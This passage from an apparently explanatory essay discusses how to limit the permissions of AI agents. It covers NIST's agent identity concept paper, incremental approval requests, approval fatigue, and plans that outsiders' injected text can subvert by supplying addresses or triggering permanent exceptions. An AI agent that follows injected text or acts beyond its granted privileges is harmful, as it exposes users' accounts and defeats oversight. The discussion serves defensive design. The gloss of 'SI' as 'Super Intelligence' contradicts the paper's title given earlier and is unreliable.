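Rules about refunds are fairly easy to write because a refund has an amount and a destination. It is harder to write rules for a request like "Sort out Dana's laptop", because the agent may have to read a manual, order a part or change a login, and nobody knows which until it starts. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, and use their labels as a substitute for it.

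In a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when a company deploys it. It also asked how an agent can prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and whether a user who may see several pieces of data separately may also see what an agent produces by combining them. The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April.

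The paper proposes a project to apply existing standards to agents, including OAuth, which lets a service issue a token with limited permissions instead of a password. The project would link each agent to the user it works for, record its actions under its own identity, and track where its inputs came from. This input tracking resembles SEAgent's graph. NIST planned to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

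The first guide would cover agents that organisations run internally, leaving public-facing agents and untrusted outside agents for later, if at all. That is a sensible start because a company controls both its internal agents and the systems they reach. But Meta's support agent served the public, and the agents that entered Hugging Face belonged to someone else, so the guide would not be written for either case.

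One commenter, the identity software company SpruceID, proposed that an agent start with limited rights and request more when it needs them. A person, or another agent with the authority to approve, would decide on each request. The request would have to make sense on its own, so that the approver could judge it without reconstructing the whole task. This suits open-ended work better than guessing every right in advance, though it replaces some of the difficulty of writing rules with repeated approval decisions. Several companies that responded to a separate NIST request for views on agent security wanted agents to have their own credentials, limited rights and very fast revocation, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's current identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents.

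Neither Ji and colleagues nor Mellafe Zuvic tested open-ended work, so the objection that rules are hard to write for such work stands. API-Bank has a known correct answer for each task, and ScopeGate's trials concerned well-defined actions such as payments. The two also disagree about who should write the rules. Ji and colleagues saved labour by having a language model draft the labels and people correct them. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from a model's output at any stage, because text that misleads the model could then alter the rules. His position is safer but takes a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. For tools that can't do much damage, it seems a tolerable risk to let a model draft the labels before the agent goes into service, with a person checking each one.

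The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk scheduled for 10 November, which still described the demonstration project as "planned". NIST has released a summary of the comments and now accepts further ones on a rolling basis, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, run by NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). The practice guide has not yet been published, but some related work is further along. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September, and Booth (2026) continued a series of posts on agent identity in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

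### Approval requests

When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, the usual solution is to ask a person, as Google's assistant does before risky operations. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on the public comments, warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. It compares this to a known attack that sends someone repeated login requests until they accept one. The comparison is plausible, but the post includes no measurements of people supervising agents. Neither do the tests of SEAgent and ScopeGate, because the rules in both blocked forbidden actions outright and never called for a person's approval.

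Human approval is more useful as a supplement to fixed rules than as a replacement for them. Suppose a help-desk agent handles 400 tickets a day and takes three sensitive actions on each. At 20 seconds per approval, a person would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a day approving 1,200 actions, and would hardly read the last few hundred. If fixed rules could settle 95% of the actions, the remaining 60 would take 20 minutes to approve.

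When SEAgent asks about an action, the user can refuse, allow it once, or always allow that pattern. The last option could make the problem of fatigue worse. It creates a permanent exception that overrides the other rules. A tired user has good reason to pick it, and the exception will apply even when a stranger's text triggers the next matching request. Such exceptions also mean the rules are no longer strictly mandatory. A company could let only administrators create them, or make them expire after a day.

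NIST's post mentions another way to reduce the number of requests, which is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task before the agent begins. Ji and colleagues found that fixing the plan's steps in advance does not by itself protect the details, because an outsider's text can still supply a name or account number that the agent fills in later. A plan that says only "send a reset link" doesn't specify where the link goes. If the plan names Dana's account and the address already registered to it, Dana can see what she is approving, and ordinary software can refuse any other address.
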